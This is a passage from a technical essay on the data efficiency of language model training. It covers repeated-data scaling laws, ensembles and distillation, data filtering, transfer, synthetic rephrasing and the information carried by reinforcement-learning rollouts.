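The starting model's ratio of training tokens to parameters matters more. Many developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheap to run, sometimes using 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. Such a model's performance is limited much more by its size than by its data. Under the refitted law, a model of unlimited size could match a billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with about 160 times less data. Dwarkesh's figure holds only for models that were compute-optimal to begin with, as he makes clear.

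The law may also not apply to infinitely large models. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. These runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute, and they were the only runs that the formula described badly. An infinitely large model would have zero tokens per parameter. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula with an extra term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. Under that formula, an infinitely large model does no better than one that has learned nothing. With an ordinary training recipe, then, increasing model size alone may reduce the data needed by less than a factor of seven.

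However, Hoffmann and colleagues mostly trained their models on each piece of text only once, and a developer with unlimited compute could train on the same text repeatedly.

### Training on the same text again

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. As new text becomes scarce relative to compute, the obvious response is to train on the same text several times.

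Muennighoff and colleagues worked out how the value of repeated text decays. For U unique tokens and R extra passes after the first, they replace D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data,

D̂ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text, later ones are worth less, and D̂ never exceeds U × (1 + R*). If R* is 15, for example, four passes over 100 million tokens are worth about 370 million fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth about 1.05 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 1.6 billion. They found that up to about four passes cost little compared with using fresh text.

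This formula resembles the product rule because it converts repeated training into an equivalent amount of fresh data. It implies that an extra pass can never do harm, but a model that sees the same text too often overfits, memorizing particular passages and getting worse at predicting new ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that the formula underestimates the loss at high repetition, most of all for large models. Their alternative counts a repeated token as a fresh one and adds a penalty. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is fitted, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token.

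They tested the model size and number of passes over the data that each formula gives as optimal. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla law gives 700 million parameters and ten passes, which led to a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, which led to a loss of 2.96. The penalty formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which led to a loss of 2.88.

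Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula for it. For each model size, they trained on different amounts of fresh text for a single pass, then used the results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five passes when training used 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text. The repeated tokens in those runs had negative value, which effective-data formulas like Muennighoff's cannot represent.

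On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. So the two uses of extra compute, a larger model and more passes, interfere with each other. Chai and Xiong predict that with 500 million unique tokens the loss reaches its minimum at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, after which more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it. This conflicts with the success of the 2.2-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. The two teams used different text and training settings, and the settings matter a great deal.

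The order of the text affects the loss even when the numbers of parameters, unique tokens and passes are the same. Chai and Xiong got much higher losses when they repeated one chunk of the data several times before moving to the next than when they spread the repeats out. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches, with less text per parameter update, can also lower the loss when data repeat. The most important setting is weight decay, the standard penalty on large parameter values. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the customary 0.1 to 1.0, the overfitting coefficient P fell by about 70 per cent.

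### Pre-training under infinite compute

Kim and colleagues ran experiments with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They first tuned the ordinary training recipe as well as they could. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first several passes through the data and then overfitted. Making the model larger helped a little, but one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75, and extra compute soon stopped helping.

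They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, separately for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. The size exponent is about three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so the same increase in size removes much more of the loss that size can remove. Because compute is free in this setting, Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes, the losses that they approach as the models grow without limit. For this recipe the asymptote is 3.43.

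With infinite compute, however, an ensemble can do better than a single infinitely large model. The paper's ensembles average the predictions of models trained separately, with different random starting values and a different order of the text. Three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the loss of 3.43 estimated for the infinitely large model, and the estimated limit for an unlimited number of them was 3.34. That limit fell to 3.27 when each model trained for longer with less weight decay, so that each overfitted more. Letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit gave an estimate of 3.17. One theory the paper cites for why ensembles help is that text contains many clues to the next token. A single model tends to rely on some of them and neglect the rest, while separately trained models rely on different ones.

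The savings of 2.29 and 5.17 times over the ordinary recipe come from these asymptotes. The limit in Dwarkesh's argument describes a single infinitely large model, but an infinite ensemble needs less than half as much data as that model, even when the model has the best weight decay. The Chinchilla law has no term for the number of models, so it cannot show this saving.

The estimate of 3.17 comes from two extrapolations, the second based on the first. The savings without extrapolation are smaller, at 2.09 times for one 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75 times for five of them.

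An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run, but a single small model can keep much of the gain through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model without distillation, so it kept 83 per cent of the improvement. Even when the text came from a single model of the same size, the new model was clearly better than the one that generated the text, and about level with the 3.43 asymptote. It had no new human-written text to learn from, so its advantage came from computation.

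The gains also appeared on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the best ensemble scored over 9 per cent better on average than the best model from the ordinary recipe. In another experiment, the team trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion more tokens of mathematical text. The default recipe brought its average score to 30.6 per cent, while smaller batches and repeated passes brought it to 35.8 per cent. Averaging eight models trained this second way raised the score to 40.6 per cent, higher than the 39.2 per cent that the default recipe reached with the full 73 billion tokens.

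### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the company Q Labs turned this problem into an open competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute. The first entry was a single model with 2.7 billion parameters, which reached a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes of training. Nine days later the record was 3.126, after 16 hours of training. That entry was an ensemble in which each model also learned from the predictions of the one before it. Some of the progress came from changes to the model's design, which needed little extra compute.

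*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), from Q Labs and Princeton University, developed this idea into a full method. An ordinary ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member is trained from scratch. The q0 method trains a few models for a long time and saves a copy of each every two passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, starts high in each two-pass cycle and ends low. The high rate pushes the model away from its last solution, and the low rate lets it settle into a new one, so the saved copies differ. After the first few cycles, each model is also trained to match the predictions of its previous copy. At the end, the method uses a small set of held-out text to set how much weight each copy gets in the average.

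The paper measures data efficiency against nanochat, an open recipe for training small models, using nanochat's best loss at each dataset size from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The first two ratios in the table come from applying the same method to losses that Mandal and colleagues report for short runs.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
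| One model, ordinary training | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3× |
| One model, ordinary training | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0× |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0× |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0× |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9× |

The headline figure of 12.9 is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because it is measured against a much weaker reference than their tuned baseline. Against that weaker reference, four ordinary passes over the data with a large model are enough for a factor of four.

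The returns to compute also diminish quickly. Increasing the number of passes 64-fold, from 4 to 256, tripled the data efficiency, while increasing it almost fourfold again, to 960, added 8 per cent. At 256 passes, q0 processes 25.6 billion tokens to match what nanochat achieves with 1.2 billion fresh ones. The full version also averages the predictions of 128 saved copies every time someone uses it.

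The scaled-up version reached a data efficiency of 16 when measured by accuracy on three tests instead of loss. This figure is sensitive to small changes in accuracy, because nanochat's accuracy hardly rises with more data in this range. Between the two q0 runs, average accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 66.0%, but data efficiency rose from 14.2 to 16.0. Q Labs also leaves open whether the methods that work best at 100 million tokens will work at larger scales.

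These results weaken Dwarkesh's argument but don't overturn its conclusion. Compute may save more data than adding parameters can, because it can also be used for more passes over the data, more models and distillation. But none of these results comes near a thousandfold saving. The most compute-intensive recipe cuts the data needed by a factor of about 13, on a very small dataset and against a weak baseline, and its gains are already levelling off.

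### Compute as the third input

The product rule has no place for compute, and this causes trouble with both of its factors. Take n first. Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal model and gets ten times as much fresh text. By the refitted Chinchilla law, the outcome depends on the budget:

| What happens to the model | Compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold | 100 times as much | Falls by 56 per cent |
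| Stays the same size | 10 times as much | Falls by 28 per cent |
| Shrinks to a tenth | Unchanged | Rises by 35 per cent |

A forecaster who knew only that the data had grown tenfold and held e fixed could not tell these cases apart. In the last case, the developer would do better not to use most of the new text.

The other factor, e, depends on compute because developers can raise sample efficiency by using more of it. An efficiency measured on a small dataset may therefore take too much compute to reach on a large one. The q0 experiments used 18 parameters for every token of text and, in the main version, 256 passes over the data. If a larger project had to keep both ratios, its compute would grow with the square of the dataset. Ten trillion tokens would then require 180 trillion parameters and about 3 × 10^30 operations. That is roughly a thousand times the compute for a model with 5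 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, which is about the size of the largest current models by Dwarkesh's rough figures. Researchers may well find versions of these methods that need less compute, and distillation already reduces the compute needed to use the resulting model. Until they do, anyone who multiplies trillions of tokens by an efficiency of 12 is also assuming, usually without saying so, that someone will pay for the compute.

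## Why some data teach more than others

The calculations so far treated every fresh token as equally useful, although a model learns far more from a page of worked algebra than from a page of spam. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson separates three ways in which a developer can be short of data, a division that Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley:

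- Quantity: the developer needs more data of a kind already in the dataset, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- Quality: the developer needs data that teach the same skills but demonstrate them better, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- Coverage: the developer needs data on skills missing from the dataset. For example, the existing data may show finished financial models in a spreadsheet but not how anyone builds one.

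The last two, quality and coverage, are hard to tell apart because both examples supply missing steps. In the product rule, a million tokens of any of the three add a million to n, so e has to account for any difference in their value, unless the forecaster changes what n counts.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers of language models usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and throw most of it away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, whose comparison of raw and filtered text came up earlier, tested five filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens:

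| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a small classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

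Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A press release may appear on hundreds of sites, and a model trained on every copy makes hundreds of passes over the same words but only one over most other pages. Chai and Xiong found that repeated text loses half its value after five to ten passes, so most of those copies waste compute.

The quality classifier is a small program that learns to tell hand-picked good examples from ordinary web pages. For DCLM-Baseline, the good examples were explanations from Reddit and answers from an instruction dataset. Its developers tried several candidates and chose the ones that gave the best scores on standard tests.

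Quality in this sense depends on the tests. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests. To reach the same scores, training on the top pages took 2.1 times less compute than training on DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered text. However, models trained this way lost some of their broader abilities. A filter's efficiency gain therefore holds for a particular target, like the other gains in earlier sections.

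The value of data also depends on the training budget. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10 per cent. When training processed 128 million pairs in total, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 per cent. Beyond 450 million, the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy, because good data lose value with repetition and eventually teach less than fresh, mediocre data. By then a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, while a model trained on everything had seen each pair three or four times.

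Goyal and colleagues could not describe this by converting each pool into an amount of effective data. In their scaling law, quality affects the exponent of the learning curve, and the exponent shrinks each time the data repeat, so there is no fixed ratio for converting data from one pool into an equivalent amount from another.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a language model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with models trained on the output of four of the five filters, but unfiltered models with 330 million parameters or more eventually beat all five. Even adding twice as much text again, with the words of each page in random order, lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model after enough training. A scrambled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other. The paper attributes the difference between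 model sizes to large models having room to learn the junk separately, while in a small model it competes with everything else.

A model will learn a false statement, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it reads it often enough. But in a small check of web pages related to test questions, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

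Filtering is still useful. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations, some 300 times the compute that Dwarkesh's rough figures imply for the largest current models. The projection also comes from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, which contain fewer duplicates than the whole crawl.

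It is less clear whether the best filter loosens steadily with compute even before the data start to repeat. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3 per cent of pages worked best at 10^20 operations and projected 30 per cent at 10^23, but their largest runs used 10^22. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran a similar comparison with a quality classifier and found no clear trend beyond the noise. It attributes the disagreement to Mizrahi and colleagues' extrapolation. The case for looser filters is strongest when a strict filter would force a developer to repeat the same text many times.

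As with pruned photographs, e depends on whether n counts the samples kept or the samples collected. If a model does equally well whether it is trained on the whole pool or on the 13 per cent of it that passes the RefinedWeb filter, the filter's e is 7.7 when n counts the samples kept and 1 when n counts the samples collected. The product is the same either way, so a forecaster can't use the product rule to decide which count to use.

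### How much earlier training is worth on a new task

A sample can also be valuable for one task and nearly useless for another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this at OpenAI by training models on English text and then fine-tuning them, that is, training them further, on code in the programming language Python. They compared each model with one of the same size that had trained only on Python, and asked how much more Python that second model would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted

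D_T = k × D_F^p × N^q,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. (The paper writes α and β for p and q, but they are not the exponents of the Chinchilla law.) The exponent q describes how much a larger model helps transfer. Hernandez and colleagues read p as a measure of distance between the two kinds of data, with smaller values for closer kinds, and k sets the overall scale. From English to Python they found k = 19,000, p = 0.18 and q = 0.38.

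In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on English and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The English training helped as much as about 300 million characters of Python would have, or 1,000 times the amount used in fine-tuning. The fitted formula gives about 470 times, so it is only a rough guide to any single case. According to the fitted formulas, replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages would make the earlier training equivalent to 3.8 times as much Python as English alone.

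The multiplier D_T/D_F is proportional to D_F^(p − 1), so with p = 0.18, ten times as much Python data cuts it by a factor of 6.6. The formula connects two of the forms that Tucker and colleagues proposed for gains in data efficiency, because earlier training would multiply the fine-tuning data by a constant if p were 1, as the product rule assumes, and add a fixed amount of data if p were 0. The measured values, 0.18 for English and 0.096 for the mixture with code, are much closer to the fixed amount. Hernandez and colleagues describe pretraining as multiplying the fine-tuning data, but the multiplier is large mainly because the fine-tuning dataset is small.

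The formula holds only while the new data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of what a model of that size could use. With plenty of Python, pretraining made small models worse. They never matched models trained on Python alone, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. The researchers called this ossification and suggested that pretraining had left the parameters in a state that was hard to change. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might remove the effect.

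Transfer may also have a limit that more pretraining can't overcome. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different law to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. This law includes a "transfer gap", the part of the loss on the new task that would remain after unlimited pretraining. Once only that gap remains, more pretraining data would not reduce the loss on the new task. The paper does not claim to have found the correct formula, but its formula allows for such a limit, whereas a simple power law for D_T can't.

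With transfer, e depends heavily on which data n counts. If n counts only the Python, the 40-million-parameter model had 300,000 samples and an e of about 1,000. If n also counts the 24 billion characters of pretraining text, e was about 0.0125, because all that text had the effect of 300 million characters. The two values of e differ by a factor of 80,000, though they describe the same model.

### A long tail of skills

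Coverage may explain why learning curves so often follow a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, each of which it has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact, or a skill such as adding two numbers. Some are useful all the time and most are needed rarely. Put in order of frequency, the k-th skill is needed in a fraction p_k of samples, with

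p_k proportional to 1/k^(α + 1).

Suppose that a network learns a skill once its training set has at least τ examples of it. In D samples, about D × p_k need skill k, so the network learns the common skills down to some skill number K, where D × p_K = τ. Solving for K gives

K proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α + 1)).

The reducible loss comes from the skills after K. Their frequencies add up to something proportional to 1/K^α. Substituting the expression for K makes the reducible loss proportional to 1/D^(α/(α + 1)), which is a power law even though the network learns each skill all at once.

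For example, let α = 0.4 and suppose a skill takes 100 examples to learn. A million random samples then teach about 320 skills, and ten million teach about 1,660. The reducible loss falls by only 48 per cent, because the additional skills are rare. The 10,000th skill appears once in about 1.2 million samples, so a network needs about 124 million random samples to learn it. A developer who knew the skill was missing could write 100 examples of it, each worth over a million random samples for learning that skill. Writing more examples of the most common skills would be worth nothing, because the network would already have learned them.

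Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 versions of a puzzle much like the lamp puzzle in the first section. Each version has 100 switches, only three of which affect the answer, and extra inputs tell the network which version it faces. The versions' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million samples, the network learned each version rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Because the dataset has only 500 versions, no number of additional samples from it would teach a network a 501st, just as no amount of web text teaches a skill that nobody has written about.

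Whether language models learn this way is less certain. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens fell gradually or in several steps, and only a few tokens showed the single sharp drop seen in the puzzle. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by deriving the power law of frequencies from a model of how data are distributed. But it implies that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

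The quantization model's exponents also fit poorly. The model predicts the exponent for data from α, the exponent for model size. In the refitted Chinchilla law, α is 0.348, which predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and attributes part of the error to modern optimizers, which speed up the learning of rare skills.

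If the theory is even roughly right, the product rule breaks down when data add new coverage. In the formula for K, the amount of data D appears only in the ratio D/τ. A method that learns a skill from 50 examples instead of 100 halves τ, which has the same effect as doubling D, so the product rule is exact in this case. New coverage leaves D and τ unchanged but alters the frequencies p_k, which the product rule doesn't include.

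### What synthetic data add

Developers who run short of good text can have a language model write more. The model usually either rephrases existing pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers, or generates new text, such as textbook chapters, from a list of topics. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these methods at Meta by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

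With a large data budget, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30 per cent. Text generated by a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion gave no further improvement and sometimes made results worse.

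This comparison used unfiltered web text as its baseline, so some of the speed-up probably comes from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could also do. Consistent with this, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting helped less with a stronger collection of web text.

The form of the rewriting matters too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled tests that generated over a trillion tokens. Pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or FAQs consistently gave better results than carefully selected web text.

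The main theoretical worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rare material in human text. Some earlier work predicted harm from even 1 per cent of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rephrased text, though their results for textbook-style text fit the prediction. However, they tested only one round of training on model output, and the worry is mainly about many successive rounds.

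#### Tokens or efficiency?

When human text is scarce, training on rephrased versions as well can work better than only repeating the original. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using their earlier setting of 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters. Repeating the text with well-tuned settings gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rephrased versions of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, a data efficiency of 1.48, and more versions seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the data efficiency to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

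A forecaster could easily count this gain twice. The 32 versions add about 3.7 billion tokens, making the dataset almost 20 times as large. A forecaster who entered the larger dataset as n and the published 1.48 as e would get 29 times the effective data, but the real gain is 1.48 times. If the synthetic tokens count as samples, e has to fall to about 0.076.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) measures the same kind of gain in extra tokens. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite documents, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model in training could still learn from. Starting with 800 million tokens of web text, a model with 400 million parameters reached the accuracy that would otherwise take 34.1 billion fresh tokens. Repeating the original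 text was equivalent to 6.6 billion fresh tokens, so the published gain over repetition is 5.2-fold. Measured against the original 800 million tokens, it would be 43-fold. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gain over repetition was 3.4-fold.

Much of the gain came from making the rewrites faithful to their source. Before this training, 35 per cent of the small model's question-and-answer rewrites were faithful; afterwards, 96 per cent were. When Yu and Xiong left out the reward for faithfulness, the gain fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

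The effective-token count here is based on accuracy on nine tests, most of them question-answering, and much of the rewritten text consists of questions and answers. At 2 billion parameters, the model trained with rewritten text beat one trained on the same number of fresh tokens, averaging 58.6 per cent against 57.8. It was well ahead on a test of common-sense questions (47.3 against 41.7) but behind on choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (53.9 against 56.5). Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the question-and-answer format.

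#### Where the extra knowledge comes from

Most of these experiments used a generator that had trained on far more text than the model under test. Roberts and colleagues measured what such a generator contributes and counted the compute for rewriting as part of the budget. Their rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters. By their formula for compute, rewriting a tenth of the text for a model with 150 million parameters adds about 75 per cent to the total, while rewriting a third of it for a model with 22 billion adds less than 2 per cent. Partly for this reason, the best share of rewritten text rose with the budget, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22.

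At the largest budget, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model with that share of rewrites. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the same model without rewrites. Qin and colleagues, extrapolating from models with at most 600 million parameters, had projected that paraphrases would stop helping beyond 7 billion. The model trained with rewrites also beat the model that wrote them on 10 of 16 collections of text, so the rewriter's ability does not strictly limit the model trained on its output.

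The largest gains, though, came where rewriting improved coverage by adding information that the web text lacked. The rewriter had trained on special collections of mathematics and code, and training on rewrites alone cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53. The compute formula implies that the 22-billion-parameter model trained on about 75 billion tokens, but its rewriter had trained on 11 trillion. The new model's sample count and compute budget exclude those 11 trillion tokens, although it gained some information from them.

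To remove this outside help, Roberts and colleagues also had models rewrite their own training data. They took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriter the same size as the final model on that text alone, and then showed it 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it the format. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a new model trained on a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best model trained on the original text alone. On question-answering tests, however, the largest model did better with repeating the original text until the compute budget exceeded six passes over the data.

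Almost no new information entered from outside in this experiment, so the gain must come mainly from computation, as it did with the ensembles and distillation in the previous section. Yu and Xiong would record the gain as more tokens, and Kim and colleagues as higher data efficiency. Forethought counts learning from synthetic data as sample efficiency, because it is concerned with how much real-world data a system needs. Roberts and colleagues keep the rewritten tokens in D and let their share change the floor of the learning curve, in which case no constant e can describe the gain. Each convention is internally consistent, and the product rule gives no reason to prefer one. A forecast that takes n from one source and e from another can be wrong by a factor of 20, as in the example of the 32 versions.

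Filtering and rephrasing also draw on a limited stock of human writing, because they extract or restate what people have already written. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. To get past that ceiling, an AI system would have to construct better examples than any it had seen, which Davidson expects to be possible but slower.

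## Reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data

Pretraining text exists before training begins, so a developer can at least count it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its own training data, and the amount depends on how much compute the developer uses to generate it. This makes n in the product rule harder to define and makes e change as the model learns.

### One training step

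Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started with a language model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. One step of their basic setup goes like this:

1. The training program draws 48 problems.
2. The model writes 16 separate solutions to each, 768 rollouts in all. It picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ. Each can run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that comes before the final answer.
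3. A checking program gives each solution a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
4. For each problem, the program subtracts the average score of the 16 solutions from each score. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution gets 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of right solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable.

The slightly changed model then attempts another 48 problems. After going through the whole set, it starts again, but it writes new solutions each time, so this differs from rereading a text. If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score becomes zero after the subtraction. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, although the model may have generated over 200,000 tokens for it.

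Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took 200 such steps with 512 problems each. The number of samples in that run depends on the unit:

| What counts as a sample | Number in the run |
|---|---|
| A problem supplied from outside | 48,000 |
| A problem drawn, counting repeats | 102,400 |
| A rollout | 1,638,400 |
| A token generated | Up to 27 billion |

If another method got the same result from 8 rollouts per problem instead of 16, it would be twice as efficient per rollout but no more efficient per problem. A result from Khatri and colleagues favours counting rollouts. With the number of rollouts per step fixed, it made almost no difference whether the model attempted many problems a few times each or fewer problems more often. They expect this may change with much larger batches.

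The choice of unit matters most when nobody supplies any examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play. Its efficiency is poor per game generated but unbounded per human game supplied, because it was given none. The product rule gives no answer when counting supplied games, since n is zero and e is infinite. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *is gpt 3 already sample efficient* used this example to argue that disputes about sample efficiency often mix up the two counts. The cost of training depends on how many games the model generates, but whether a developer can run out of data depends on how many must be supplied.

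AlphaZero did depend on two outside inputs that neither count includes: the exact rules, which let it simulate any game, and a definitive result at the end of each game. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests come close to providing both, but legal advice does not, so a developer can't as easily use compute to generate useful samples of it.

### Bits per sample

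Dwarkesh argues in *bits per sample* that a rollout usually teaches much less than a token of pretraining text. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the next word after "The sky is". In pretraining, the text shows the model the right answer, which carries −log₂(1/100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) In reinforcement learning, the model would have to guess. It might try "halcyon" and learn only that this is wrong, then try "serendipity", and so on for about 100,000 guesses until it tried "blue".

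If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The result is most informative when it is hardest to predict, which is at a success rate of 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives the chance that 16 rollouts include at least one success and one failure, without which the training step described above learns nothing from the problem.

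| Success rate | Most bits per rollout | Chance that 16 rollouts are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 0.016% |

With the same training method and the same kind of task, a rollout can therefore carry almost 90 times as much information at a success rate of 50 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. Efficiency depends on what the model can already do. As the model improves, the information per rollout rises until the success rate reaches 50 per cent, then falls. A forecaster who measures e at one point in training can't assume that it will hold later, because training on the samples changes it.

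Developers keep the success rate in the useful range by pretraining the model, and they can also start with easy tasks and move on to harder ones. Self-play keeps it there automatically, because a player who faces an equally good opponent wins about half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the size of this gap in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning rollout of over 10,000 tokens gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token task for an AI agent gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. By these estimates, the 1.6 million rollouts in Cheng and colleagues' run carried no more information than about 550,000 tokens of ordinary text, the length of a few novels.

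The product rule would still hold if the gap were constant, but harder tasks tend to need longer rollouts. While the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, the average rollout grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If each rollout gives one result, each token provides about one-eighteenth as much information at the end of training as at the start, so e per token falls during training.

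### Why so few bits can go so far

Dwarkesh's graph is wrong to show reinforcement learning conveying more information than pretraining once the success rate passes 50 per cent, because anyone who learns the correct answer also learns whether their guess was correct. He also plots the success rate on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the useful range into a small space at the end. His reason is that each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of compute, but scaling laws describe loss and do not imply this about success rates. Readers of the essay pointed out that a scale based on the error rate would instead give more space to high success rates. These objections don't affect the formula for H(p) or the fact that models start with very low success rates on hard tasks.

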